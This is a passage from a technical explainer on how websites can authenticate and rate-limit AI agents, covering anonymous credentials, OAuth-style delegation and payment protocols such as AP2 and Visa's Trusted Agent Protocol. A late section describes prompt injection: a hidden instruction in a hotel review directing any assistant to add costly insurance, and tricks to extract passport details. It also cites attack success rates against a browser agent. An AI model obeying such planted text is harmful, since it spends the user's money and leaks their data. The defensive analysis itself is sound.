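The list of changes doesn't include a reason, but the old rule would have been hard to apply. If someone runs an agent for themselves, with keys on their own domain, each key is tied to one person, whatever they call it. A site also can't tell from a public key how many people use it.

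Meunier and Major kept a related formal recommendation that signers take care not to sign information that could link a person's activity in different contexts. A start-up that sent every site the same number for a given user would go against that advice, even if all its users shared one key.

### One heavy user among 8,000

In this example with invented numbers, the start-up has 8,000 users, and the airline allows it 10,000 requests an hour. In a normal hour, 400 users look for flights and make 20 requests each, or 8,000 requests in total. Then one more user tells the assistant to copy every fare on the site, which takes 6,000 requests.

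The total is now 14,000. If the requests arrive at a steady rate, the start-up reaches its limit after about 43 minutes, when the scraper has made about 4,300 requests. The airline then turns away all the start-up's users for the other 17 minutes. If the airline raised the limit to 14,000, it would turn nobody away, but the scraper would get every fare.

A limit of 100 requests an hour for each user would solve this. The scraper would get 100 requests, the others would get their 8,000, and the total would stay below 10,000. The airline would still need the overall limit, because 8,000 users making 100 requests each could send 800,000.

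The simplest option is for the start-up to enforce the limit itself. It already knows its users and can do this today. But the airline can't check that it does, and the start-up would have to track a different limit for every site.

Alternatively, the start-up could send a pseudonymous tag, a code that stands for the user, in a signed header. It could calculate the tag like this:

```
tag = HMAC(secret, user + site + date)
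```

HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret and a text into a short code, which serves here as the user's tag. Without the secret, nobody can work out the user from the tag. The traveller would have one tag at the airline all day, a different one at a pharmacy, and new ones the next day. The airline could count the requests for each tag and block a tag whose requests caused problems. It could also quote the tag in a complaint to the start-up, which could then look up the user.

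Web Bot Auth lets a signer add and sign headers of its own, but it doesn't define a user tag, so the airline and the start-up would have to agree on one. The airline would also have to trust the start-up not to give one user several tags. Even then, the tag lets the airline see everything that one user looked at that day. If the user logs in, the airline can attach a name to all of it.

With an anonymous credential, the user's software can prove to the airline that it is within its limit without revealing which requests came from the same user.

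| | Limit on the operator | Pseudonymous tag | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper's requests in the example | About 4,300 | 100 | 100 |
| Effect on other users | Locked out for 17 minutes | None | None |
| Can the airline link one user's requests? | No | Yes, until the tag changes | No |
| Can the airline stop one user? | No | Yes, until the tag changes | Yes, until the user can get a new credential |
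| Can a complaint lead to the user? | Only through the start-up's own logs | Yes, through the tag | Not through the credential |
| Available now? | Yes | By private agreement | Only in simpler forms |

The tag suits a site that expects to make complaints. If the site only needs to control its load, as is probably true for most fare searches, the credential suits it better.

### Privacy Pass

According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), the simpler forms are based on Privacy Pass, a protocol that researchers developed in 2018 so that users of the anonymity network Tor would face fewer Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. A user passes a check once, receives a batch of tokens, and later spends them at websites. Nobody can match a spent token to the user who received it.

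Cloudflare described how this could work for agents. The traveller logs in to the start-up, which lets each user have, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. Each token comes about as follows:

1. The user's software picks a random 32-byte value, `k`, called a nullifier.
2. It disguises `k` and sends the result to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised value without seeing `k`.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on `k`. The token consists of `k` and the signature.
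5. The software sends the token to the airline, which checks the signature and makes sure that it has not seen `k` before.

In the RSA version of this disguise, the issuer signs a number `m` by raising it to a secret power `d`, and anyone can undo this by raising the result to a public power `e`. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The software calculates `m` from `k`, picks a random number `r` and sends `m × r^e`. The issuer returns `(m × r^e)^d`, which equals `m^d × r`. The software divides by `r` to get `m^d`, the signature on `m`. Because `r` is random, the issuer can't recognise `m^d` when it turns up later.

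Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when the issuer creates it. Cloudflare considers this cost too high for general use, but the 8,100 requests in the invented example would need only about 4 megabytes an hour. Two other limitations matter more to the airline:

- A user can't safely spend the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare `k` and link the visits. The 100 tokens therefore have to cover all the sites the user visits, and the airline can't have a separate limit of its own.
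- Nobody can take a token back. If the airline detects an attack after ten requests, it can refuse the bad requests, but the attacker can still spend the other 90 tokens.

*On the Security of Rate-limited Privacy Pass*, by Chu, Do and Hanzlik, studied a rate-limited version of Privacy Pass that Hendrickson and colleagues had proposed to the IETF. The IETF is discussing two newer designs. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a user contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of requests at each site. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a counter whose value the site never sees. The site can still check that the counter is high enough, and it then returns a new credential with the counter raised or lowered.

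ACT lets the airline reward good behaviour and cut off bad behaviour, but the user must wait for a new credential before making the next request. Browsers often send dozens of requests at once to load a page, so the airline would probably check the credential once per page. ARC allows simultaneous requests, but the issuer fixes the limit in advance. In the basic versions of both, the issuer and the site must share a private key, so only a site behind Cloudflare could accept a credential that Cloudflare issued.

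Privacy Pass is widely used. Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that it handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's IP addresses. Mozilla says Apple uses Privacy Pass for Private Relay, which is one of these services, and for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. Kagi uses it for private web searches. In each case, a few companies agreed beforehand on who issues tokens and who accepts them. The airline and the start-up have no such agreement, and neither do most sites and agents.

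### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

Rescorla and Barnes designed Anonymous Bot Authentication for parties that have never dealt with each other. The July 2026 version relies on an architecture by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, let a site start with the trust that someone else has in a client and then adjust it as the client behaves well or badly. For a bot visiting the airline, it works like this:

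1. The bot registers with an anchor, the body that vets bots. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a block of IP addresses.
2. The anchor gives the bot an endorsement, a signed statement that the bot can use at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to the airline, the bot sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the airline that the bot has a valid endorsement from that anchor without showing the endorsement itself.
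4. The proof includes a nullifier, which depends on the endorsement, the airline's domain and the current time window. The bot's proofs look different each time, but its nullifier at the airline stays the same until the window ends.
5. If the nullifier is new, the airline issues a credential with a usage limit, such as 100 requests.
6. The bot presents the credential with its later requests until it reaches the limit.

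The nullifier stops the bot from collecting ten credentials with one endorsement. It resembles the start-up's daily tag, but the bot shows it only when asking for a credential, so the nullifier doesn't link the requests that follow. A general zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing power and data than an ACT credential, so the bot makes the proof once and then switches to the credential.

The airline can run steps 5 and 6 itself or leave them to another company, which the draft calls a moderator. The same party issues and checks the credential, so no one has to share a private key.

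The airline learns from the proof that the anchor has approved this bot and that the bot has not already used this endorsement there in the current window. If several anchors have equivalent standards, the proof can also hide which one approved the bot, but the airline must then give all their bots the same limit.

In return, the airline gives up the ability to keep allow lists and deny lists, audit particular bots, and match a bot to a name in robots.txt. Rescorla and Barnes deliberately accept these losses because the same controls would let a housing site block a bot that checks for discrimination, or a government site block one that tracks law enforcement.

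The airline can still block a misbehaving bot by refusing to renew its credential, as Mozilla describes for a related design. But the block lasts only until the next time window begins, when the bot can use its endorsement again. A longer window makes blocks last longer, but an honest bot that loses its credential in a crash must also wait longer to replace it.

Crawlers and user-directed agents may need different versions of the scheme. Rescorla and Barnes mention a more efficient kind of endorsement that works only once, so a client needs a new one for each site. They warn that this is awkward for crawlers, which contact many sites. An assistant comparing fares at three airlines would need only three endorsements. An airline can also set a high limit for an anchor that vets crawlers and a low one for an anchor that vets assistants.

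### Does it hide the operator, the user or both?

Rescorla and Barnes discuss bots and their operators but do not say what happens when thousands of people direct one bot. What happens in that case depends on who registers.

| Who gets the endorsement? | Does the site learn the operator? | Does the site learn the user? | Whom does the limit cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up, from an outside anchor | No | No | All 8,000 users together |
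| Each user, from an outside anchor | No | No | One user |
| Each user, from the start-up acting as anchor | Yes, unless the proof hides the anchor | No | One user |

The first arrangement is closest to the draft, but it doesn't help with the scraper among 8,000 users. It hides the start-up's name from the airline and leaves the shared limit in place. The user gains nothing, because a signature from the start-up would not have named the user.

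The other two arrangements appear in PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), the project MoLE grew out of. Cloudflare announced in June 2026 that it was developing PACT with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. In Mozilla's account, an agent can carry its user's credentials, and the user is then accountable for what the agent does. The site need not give the agent more access than it would give the user. Alternatively, the agent's operator can run an anchor and vouch for its agents.

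The airline would probably benefit most from an ordinary signature from the start-up combined with an anonymous credential for each of the start-up's users. The airline would know whom to contact from the signature, and could use the credential to limit the scraper without exposing the other users' searches. Because the signature identifies the operator, this approach would not suit the consumer group that checks prices.

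The airline would still have to trust the start-up to issue one endorsement per user, as it would with tags. If the assistant runs in a remote browser, the start-up's servers may also hold everyone's credentials. A dishonest start-up could use them all for its own crawl, at up to 800,000 requests an hour. Cloudflare expects reputation to discourage this, since an issuer can stop trusting a platform that lets its users have too many tokens. An outside anchor would avoid the conflict of interest only if users also kept their credentials where the start-up could not access them.

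PACT would make the user harder to identify than the original Anonymous Bot Authentication does, because it always hides which of the site's trusted anchors vouched for a visitor. Mozilla argues that sites can still decide how to treat agents by choosing which anchors to accept. That works if a site wants to reject an operator's anchor entirely. But if the airline accepts both the start-up's anchor and a phone company's, it can't tell which one vouched for a given visitor. It also can't detect an agent that uses its user's own credentials.

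### Cheap registration and proof of personhood

A per-user limit works only if it is hard for one user to pose as several. With a limit of 100 requests an hour, the scraper in the example needs 60 accounts to make 6,000. If accounts are free, a script can open them in minutes. Rescorla and Barnes list this as one weakness of their design, since a bot can collect many credentials where registration is cheap and standards are low.

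A registration fee high enough to stop a scraper would drive away almost everyone else first. At Rescorla and Barnes's example price of $100, 60 registrations cost $6,000. A scraper that used them around the clock for 30 days could make 4.3 million requests, at about a seventh of a cent each. The traveller would have to pay $100 to search for one flight.

Mozilla therefore wants anchors to rely on scarce things that people already have, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. A VPN provider could vouch for its subscribers, whom sites often block because they share IP addresses. But the protection is only as strong as the weakest anchor a site accepts. The site can't see which anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give all new visitors the same starting limit, and an attacker will go to whichever anchor is easiest to fool.

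Mozilla proposes that each visitor send an encrypted record of the anchor it used, so that sites can find the weak anchors. Several parties would jointly add up these records without reading any individual record. The airline might learn that half of its abusive traffic came through one anchor, and stop accepting that anchor, without learning which anchor any visitor had used.

Proof of personhood goes further, aiming to give each person exactly one credential. Tools for Humanity scans people's irises so that nobody can register twice for its World ID. Biometric Update reported that the company has also proposed an identity framework for AI agents with Cloudflare. An agent carrying such a credential would show that a distinct person was using it, and the scraper's 59 extra accounts would no longer work.

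It could still pay 59 other people to lend their credentials. The check would also exclude anyone who could not or would not enrol, and the airline would not learn whether the person had approved a particular purchase. The airline does not need proof of personhood to limit fare searches.

Press reports have sometimes confused PACT with these schemes. In Mozilla's design, the site learns only whether the visitor is within its rate limit, and someone might qualify for a token just by paying for a VPN. But TechRadar's *Web browsers and Cloudflare team up to authenticate human traffic* called the tokens "personhood" tokens, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* said they would prove that a visitor is a human or an authorised bot.

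Tying credentials to hardware is another way to make them scarce. Apple's Private Access Tokens have done this since 2022, and Mozilla objects that people would then need an approved device from one of a few manufacturers to use the web. Cloudflare shares the worry and warns that a system built to let people prove something can turn into one that requires them to. Its proposed test is whether anyone can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access. Cloudflare says the work should stop if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

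### What could go wrong

According to Cloudflare, a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. The open web today is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new identity. Anonymous credentials add accountability while keeping anonymity, so on this view they give up decentralisation, and someone has to govern who may vouch for whom.

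That gives the anchors power. Rescorla and Barnes think the system works best if bots need only a few credentials, which is easiest with a small number of anchors. They compare this to the web's certificate authorities, a fairly small group of organisations that vouch for millions of websites. They also expect that a large content delivery network could run its own anchor, but that bots wouldn't bother to register with a small site's anchor. rud.is objects to this concentration of power in the title of *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026). Mozilla replies that each site chooses its own moderator and each moderator its own anchors, but concedes that cautious sites may stick to a few familiar ones.

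The anonymity can also fail. A user is hidden only among the others who hold credentials from the same anchor, so if the anchor is a start-up with three users, the site knows the visitor is one of those three. A dishonest anchor could give every user a different key, so that each proof would identify one person. Rescorla and Barnes suggest mechanisms to detect this by checking whether everyone sees the same keys. IP addresses, cookies and logins can also identify a visitor, even if the credential doesn't.

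A mistake in the details could have the same effect. In July, Rescorla and Barnes raised as an open issue that the nullifier in one of the MoLE protocols did not appear to depend on the site. If it does not, an endorsement would produce the same nullifier at the airline and the pharmacy, and the two could match their records. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their own design has not had much security analysis either.

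Some abuse also becomes harder to detect. In credential stuffing, an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. If 1,000 anonymous clients each try three passwords at the airline, each stays far below its limit, and the anonymous credentials don't show whether one attacker controls all the clients. Two clients can also pool their allowances by dividing up the sites they visit. The airline would have to rely on IP addresses and behaviour to detect such attacks, as it does now.

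## How can an agent prove that a user authorised an action?

When the start-up's assistant submits a booking, the airline may want to know whether the assistant sent it, whether the traveller allowed the assistant to book, and whether this is the flight the traveller wanted. A Web Bot Auth signature shows only who sent the request.

In Digital Commerce 360's *Visa, Mastercard both launch agentic AI payments tools* (2025), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, lists much the same questions for merchants: how to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, and how to know that the consumer authorised the purchase and that the agent followed the consumer's instructions.

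| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's assistant sent this request | A Web Bot Auth signature | A scraper copies the assistant's User-Agent text |
| The traveller authorised the assistant | A delegation proof | The start-up books a flight that nobody asked for |
| The traveller wanted this booking | Only indirect evidence, such as spending limits or a final confirmation | The assistant books the wrong month |

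A delegation proof is signed data showing that a particular user allowed an agent to do particular things.

### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is the standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. If the airline supported it, the booking would start like this:

1. The assistant sends the traveller to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
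2. The traveller logs in there and approves the list. The assistant never sees the password.
3. The airline issues the assistant an access token, which works for a limited time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to its later requests.

The token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "traveller-7421",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" },
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
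  "exp": 1796122800
}
```

The airline issued this token (`iss`) for the traveller's account (`sub`), and it expires at 11:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 (`exp`). The `act` field, called the actor claim, identifies the assistant as the party using the account. The airline can therefore distinguish the assistant's actions from the traveller's own, and let the assistant book flights but not change the account's email address.

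The actor claim comes from RFC 8693, an IETF standard published in 2020. If the assistant passes the job to a second agent, a new token can name both agents, one inside the other. But RFC 8693 tells sites to base access decisions only on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as background information.

A basic OAuth token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. Web Bot Auth could help if the start-up's signature covered the header that carries the token and the airline checked that the signer matched the `act` field. A thief would then need the start-up's private key as well. The IETF's OAuth group is considering something similar. Its July 2026 agenda includes a talk on using HTTP signatures to prove that whoever sends a token also holds the right key (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026).

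OAuth also requires the traveller to have an account at the airline, and the start-up usually has to register with the airline beforehand. Simple scopes such as `flights:book` can't express "no more than $400", although a later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows structured details such as an amount.

### Proposals designed for agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) is an early research proposal, not a standard. It extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and states what the agent may do. The paper also suggests translating a user's instructions from ordinary language into precise permissions that software can enforce.

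Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a separate protocol, AAuth. Hardt (2026) points out in *AAuth Protocol* that an OAuth client has no identity of its own, so GitHub does not recognise the identifier that Google gives it. AAuth gives each agent an identifier and a signing key that any site can check without prior registration. It uses the same signature format as Web Bot Auth.

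AAuth also adds a person server, which represents the user. If the airline accepted AAuth, a booking could work as follows:

1. The assistant sends the airline a signed request with a token that names the traveller's person server.
2. The airline replies with a token describing the access that the assistant needs.
3. The assistant takes that token to the person server, which obtains the traveller's consent.
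4. The person server issues a token that identifies the traveller and confirms the consent.
5. The assistant sends this token to the airline with another signed request, and the airline applies its own rules.

The airline doesn't need a prior agreement with the person server. That makes AAuth easy to adopt, but a scraper's operator could set up a person server and invent thousands of consenting people. AAuth limits the damage by treating the same user identifier from two person servers as two different people, so the operator couldn't take over an existing customer's identity. The airline would still have to decide which person servers to trust.

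AAuth also has an optional feature called a mission, in which the agent describes in ordinary language what it intends to do and the person server compares later requests with that description. A human or an AI can make the final decision. With a mission, the person server could catch an assistant that set out to book a flight and then tried to order gift cards, which it might miss with only a list of scopes.

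This approach may reduce users' privacy. Under Hardt's *AAuth Bootstrap* (2026), a companion draft for agents that companies run for their customers, a user keeps one agent identity across all devices. If the assistant shows that identity to both the airline and a pharmacy, the two companies could match their records. They could do the same if each user had a separate Web Bot Auth key.

AAuth is at an early stage. The main draft had reached its tenth numbered revision by August 2026 but still listed its working group as "TBD", and the companion draft expired in October. AAuth also depends on a new header for distributing signing keys. In February, Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP group whether it wanted to adopt that header. Hardt's August draft still cited the header's specification under the name of an individual proposal.

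### Chains of agents

The start-up's assistant might hand the booking to a specialist agent that another company runs. The airline would then receive a request from a company the traveller has never heard of.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a header that carries the whole chain of permissions. Each link states what the next agent may do and when the permission expires. A link can narrow the permission it received but can't widen it or make it last longer. The site checks every link and rejects the whole chain if any link breaks this rule.

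In Hassan's example, a person allows a general assistant to view, create and pay for car rental bookings. The assistant passes only the first two permissions to a specialist agent. If the specialist then tries to pay, the rental company refuses, because the last link doesn't include that permission.

The design would handle a price cap badly. It compares permissions as exact text, so the airline's software wouldn't treat `pay-up-to-300` as narrower than `pay-up-to-400`. An assistant with a $400 limit couldn't give the specialist a $300 limit unless the traveller had also listed `pay-up-to-300` at the start.

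Hassan's signatures also carry a different tag from Web Bot Auth's. An agent using both would therefore have to sign the request twice, which the signature format permits. On privacy, Hassan takes the opposite approach to AAuth's companion draft by requiring an agent identifier that stays the same at one site but can't be linked across sites.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists requirements for a mechanism but doesn't propose one. One requirement is that a site check both the agent's permission and the user's rights. Suppose a traveller's assistant may change bookings, and someone tricks it into changing a stranger's. An airline that checked only the assistant's permission would allow the change. If the assistant instead inherited all the traveller's rights, an attacker who took over the assistant would gain them too.

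Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism supports cancellation and shared audit records while also letting a site independently check a delegation chain that began at another organisation. RFC 8693 tokens can list the parties in a chain, but they don't let the site verify that each step only narrowed the permission.

| Proposal | What it binds together | Who vouches for the user's consent | Status |
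|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with the actor claim | The user's account, the current agent and its scopes | The service that issues the token | IETF standard since 2020 |
| South and colleagues | The user's identity, the agent's identity and its permissions | The issuer of the delegation token | Research proposal |
| AAuth | The agent's key, the user and consent to a type of access | The person server | Individual draft |
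| Hassan | Each agent's permission and the one it came from | The issuer of the first link | Individual draft, first version |

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Payment companies have done more to combine the two identities, because a bank or card network already knows the customer. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa keeps a registry of approved agents, and each agent signs its requests with its own key. Merchants, or companies such as Cloudflare acting for them, check the signatures against the registry.

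The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen describe two additions in *Securing agentic commerce*. A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and every signature must include a nonce. Cloudflare rejects repeated nonces under this protocol, but not in ordinary Web Bot Auth signatures.

The agent can also send data showing whether the customer has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. An airline could use this data to recognise a frequent flyer before the traveller logs in. The agent may add payment details.

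But the agent appears to sign these statements itself. According to an outside guide, Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent uses one key to sign its request, the customer data and the payment data. If so, the airline can verify that a Visa-approved agent named this traveller, but it has no signature from the traveller. Lohe and Allen write that a browsing signature verifies that the agent acts for a particular cardholder, but their sample request doesn't identify one.

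Visa and the bank hold most of the evidence of the traveller's approval. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes payment tokens that replace the card number and work only for an authorised agent, and a passkey that lets the customer approve with a fingerprint or face scan. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, a Visa executive says the company links the customer to the agent and to the payment credential, and that this link includes the limits of the agent's authority. This suggests that a spending limit is attached to the credential, so Visa or the bank would enforce it when the airline requested payment.

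### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Unlike Visa's signatures, AP2 can give the merchant a permission signed by the customer. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls these permissions mandates and defines two kinds. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies handling the money receive a Payment Mandate, which covers how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping, says that the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

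If the customer is present, they see the final order and sign both mandates. Otherwise, they sign two "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs two "closed" mandates for a specific order. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

The customer signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen whose software must not rely on an AI model. The agent drafts the mandates, and if someone has misled it into writing a limit of $4,000 instead of $400, the trusted surface lets the customer see the wrong figure before signing.

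AP2 also allows a weaker arrangement, in which the agent's provider signs for the customer. The start-up would show the traveller the limits, get their approval and then sign with its own key. The airline could still check the mandate, but it would have only the start-up's word that the traveller had approved it. A dishonest start-up could create a mandate that the traveller had never seen.

Version 0.2 is the current specification. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups will continue to standardise it.

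### Mastercard's scheme

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth to identify registered agents, much as Visa's protocol does. To prove the customer's permission, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) adds a chain of up to three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that provides the payment credential | The customer's email address, the last four digits of the card and the customer's public key | About a year |
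| Permission | The customer's device | The final order, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final order; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| Purchase | The agent | Final payment details for the network and the final order for the merchant | About five minutes |

When the customer approves the exact order, the agent only forwards it, so no purchase layer is needed. The customer must first complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint scan, according to the FIDO Alliance, which describes Verifiable Intent as a joint project of Mastercard and Google.

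Software can enforce limits on how much the agent may pay and to whom, but descriptions such as a product's brand, colour or size are only for information. A traveller could therefore rely on the scheme to enforce a $400 limit, but probably not a request for "a morning flight with a window seat".

The specification was still a draft (version 0.1) in spring 2026. Mastercard said in its *Verifiable Intent* announcement that developer tools for using the specification with Agent Pay would follow.

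| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | AP2 | Mastercard's Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the permission? | The customer approves with Visa or the bank, and the merchant sees the agent's signature | The customer, or the agent's provider for them | The customer's device |
| What can the merchant learn about the customer? | Whether they have an account or have dealt with the merchant before, and optional payment data | The order and the limits that apply to it | The order and any identity details its role requires |
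| Who checks the spending limit? | Apparently Visa or the bank | The company that supplies the payment credential, and the card network if involved | Probably the card network |

AP2's Checkout Mandate has no field for the customer's name, so a shop selling something for collection might learn much less about the customer than an airline, which needs the traveller's name for the ticket.

### A flight with a $400 limit

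Suppose the traveller asks the assistant to watch one return flight to New York for a week and buy it once the fare is $400 or less. The traveller won't be present when the price drops, so the assistant drafts open mandates. The main part of the Payment Mandate, using the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, could look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
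      "currency": "USD", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "airline-1", "name": "Example Airline" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo...JN8" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { ...the assistant's public key... } },
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796724000
}
```

The limit is in cents, so 40000 means $400. The reference ties the payment to the open Checkout Mandate, which names the airline and the flight. The permission expires after seven days, and AP2 recommends using the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

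The booking then proceeds as follows:

1. The trusted surface shows the traveller both mandates. The traveller approves with a fingerprint, and the traveller's key signs them.
2. On the fourth day the fare falls to $385. The assistant puts together the booking, and the airline signs an offer containing the flight and the price.
3. The assistant signs closed mandates for that offer. Each contains a digest of the airline's offer, which ties it to that flight and price.
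4. The assistant sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as the traveller's digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, the airline's name and that 38500 is no more than 40000. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the airline. The airline checks that the closed mandate matches its offer and that the open mandate allows this flight.
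6. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this booking and takes the payment.
7. The processor and the airline each sign a receipt.

The airline signs the offer, the traveller signs the limits, and the assistant signs the choice. If the traveller later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what each party agreed to. However, AP2 doesn't specify who should bear the loss.

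The airline doesn't need to see the $400 limit, because the credential provider enforces it. This protects the traveller, since an airline that knew the limit could raise a $385 fare to $400. The protection is weaker if the airline processes its own payments, which AP2 allows, because the processor may receive the Payment Mandate with the limit in it.

| What the assistant tries | What happens |
|---|---|
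| The chosen flight at $385 | The purchase goes through |
| The chosen flight at $415 | The credential provider refuses because the price is over the limit |
| A $385 payment to another company | The credential provider refuses because the mandate names only the airline |
| A second $385 ticket with the same mandates | The assistant must not try this, and the payment companies may refuse it |
| A $385 flight on the wrong date | The airline refuses if the Checkout Mandate identifies the flight precisely |

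Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to reuse its open mandates while an earlier purchase is pending or after it has succeeded. Payment companies may reject a duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A faulty assistant could therefore buy a second ticket and spend $770 in total under a $400 limit if nobody tracked its purchases. AP2 also has a total budget, but that is meant for mandates the agent may use several times.

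AP2's Checkout Mandate has only two built-in types of limit, the merchant's name and a list of acceptable product codes and quantities. The list can rule out a ticket for the wrong date if the airline's product code identifies the route, date and cabin, but not if one code covers every economy ticket to New York. AP2 lets developers define new types of limit, so airlines could agree on one for travel dates.

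Developers should also check the units of the price limit. AP2 defines it as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote 40000 to mean cents and another read it as dollars, the traveller's limit would be $40,000 instead of $400.

### When an authorised purchase isn't what the user wanted

A traveller can approve a booking by mistake, or the assistant can misunderstand the request. An attacker can also cause errors through prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in a hotel review for any assistant that reads it to add the most expensive travel insurance to its user's booking. If the assistant follows the instruction, the airline receives a genuine signature, and perhaps a valid permission, for something the traveller never wanted.

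Reece notes that limits on delegated authority don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every AI model in the process as a potential attacker.

Tests of browsing agents support some of this caution, although the success rates of attacks have fallen. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on 123 test cases aimed at its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, but still called the risk meaningful. These figures describe deliberate attacks, not ordinary visits, and both models and attacks have changed since. Even a low rate can still matter on a popular page, because if 10,000 agents read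 an attack that works 1% of the time, about 100 will follow it.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack, though they don't make success less likely. With the mandates above, the misled assistant couldn't pay an attacker's shop or spend $2,000 on one ticket. If the Checkout Mandate listed only the flight, the airline would also have to reject a booking with insurance added. A looser mandate that allowed any purchase from the airline would permit the insurance as long as the total stayed within $400.

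Payment limits don't protect the traveller's personal details. The assistant needs a name and perhaps a passport number to make a booking, and an attacker could trick it into entering them on another site. Neither mandate applies because no payment takes place. The start-up can reduce this risk by having one agent read reviews, without the passport number or permission to pay, and another book the flight without reading reviews.

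A confirmation before purchase can catch errors that fall within the limits. The traveller would see the insurance on the final order and could remove it. The confirmation works best if the trusted surface shows the airline's signed offer, because a misled assistant could otherwise display one order and submit another. Reece adds that a signed approval proves what the system committed to show the person, not what they noticed or understood. A traveller who approves many requests a day may stop reading them.

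Requiring confirmation also makes an assistant that can buy while the traveller is asleep less convenient. A sensible compromise is to require it only for purchases that are expensive, unusual or hard to reverse. Under AP2, the airline can send an unclear order back to the traveller for approval, even if the traveller had planned to be absent. Reece wants the confirmation requirement to still apply when one agent passes the task to another, and wants each approval to cover one exact action and work only once.

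These protections are hardest to apply to a local browser agent that uses the traveller's own login. The agent can act through the traveller's session without presenting a mandate or token, and it may be able to click "Confirm" itself. Reece points out that when an agent acts with the user's own credentials, no record can prove that somebody other than the agent approved the action. The airline or the bank could ask for approval in the traveller's banking app, as banks already do for some online card payments, but this helps only if the agent can't operate that app too.

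## Should rules written for crawlers apply to an agent fetching for a person?

After verifying a signature, a site still has to decide which rules the visitor should follow. Site owners usually put their rules for automated visitors in robots.txt, a file they have used since the 1990s to direct search crawlers. Companies that run AI agents disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent fetching a page at a person's request.

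### What robots.txt covers

The airline would publish its file at airline.example/robots.txt. It might contain two groups of rules:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

With this file, the airline tells GPTBot to stay off the whole site and every other crawler to stay out of the account pages. A crawler follows the group that names it, and uses the group with the asterisk only if no group names it.

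The robots.txt format spread informally for nearly three decades before it became an official standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The standard covers crawlers, which it describes as automatic clients. Crawlers are requested to honour the rules, but the rules are not a form of access control. A crawler that ignores a Disallow line still gets the page unless the site also blocks the crawler. Nottingham also distinguishes stating a preference from enforcing one.

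The traveller's assistant is hard to place under that definition. It is automatic in the sense that software chooses each page it opens, but it visited the airline's site only because the traveller asked. Google classifies these programs by how the visit starts. It defines a crawler as a program that discovers and scans sites automatically, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request for a user. Google also counts Google-Agent as a fetcher, although that agent moves around a site and performs actions, which takes many requests.

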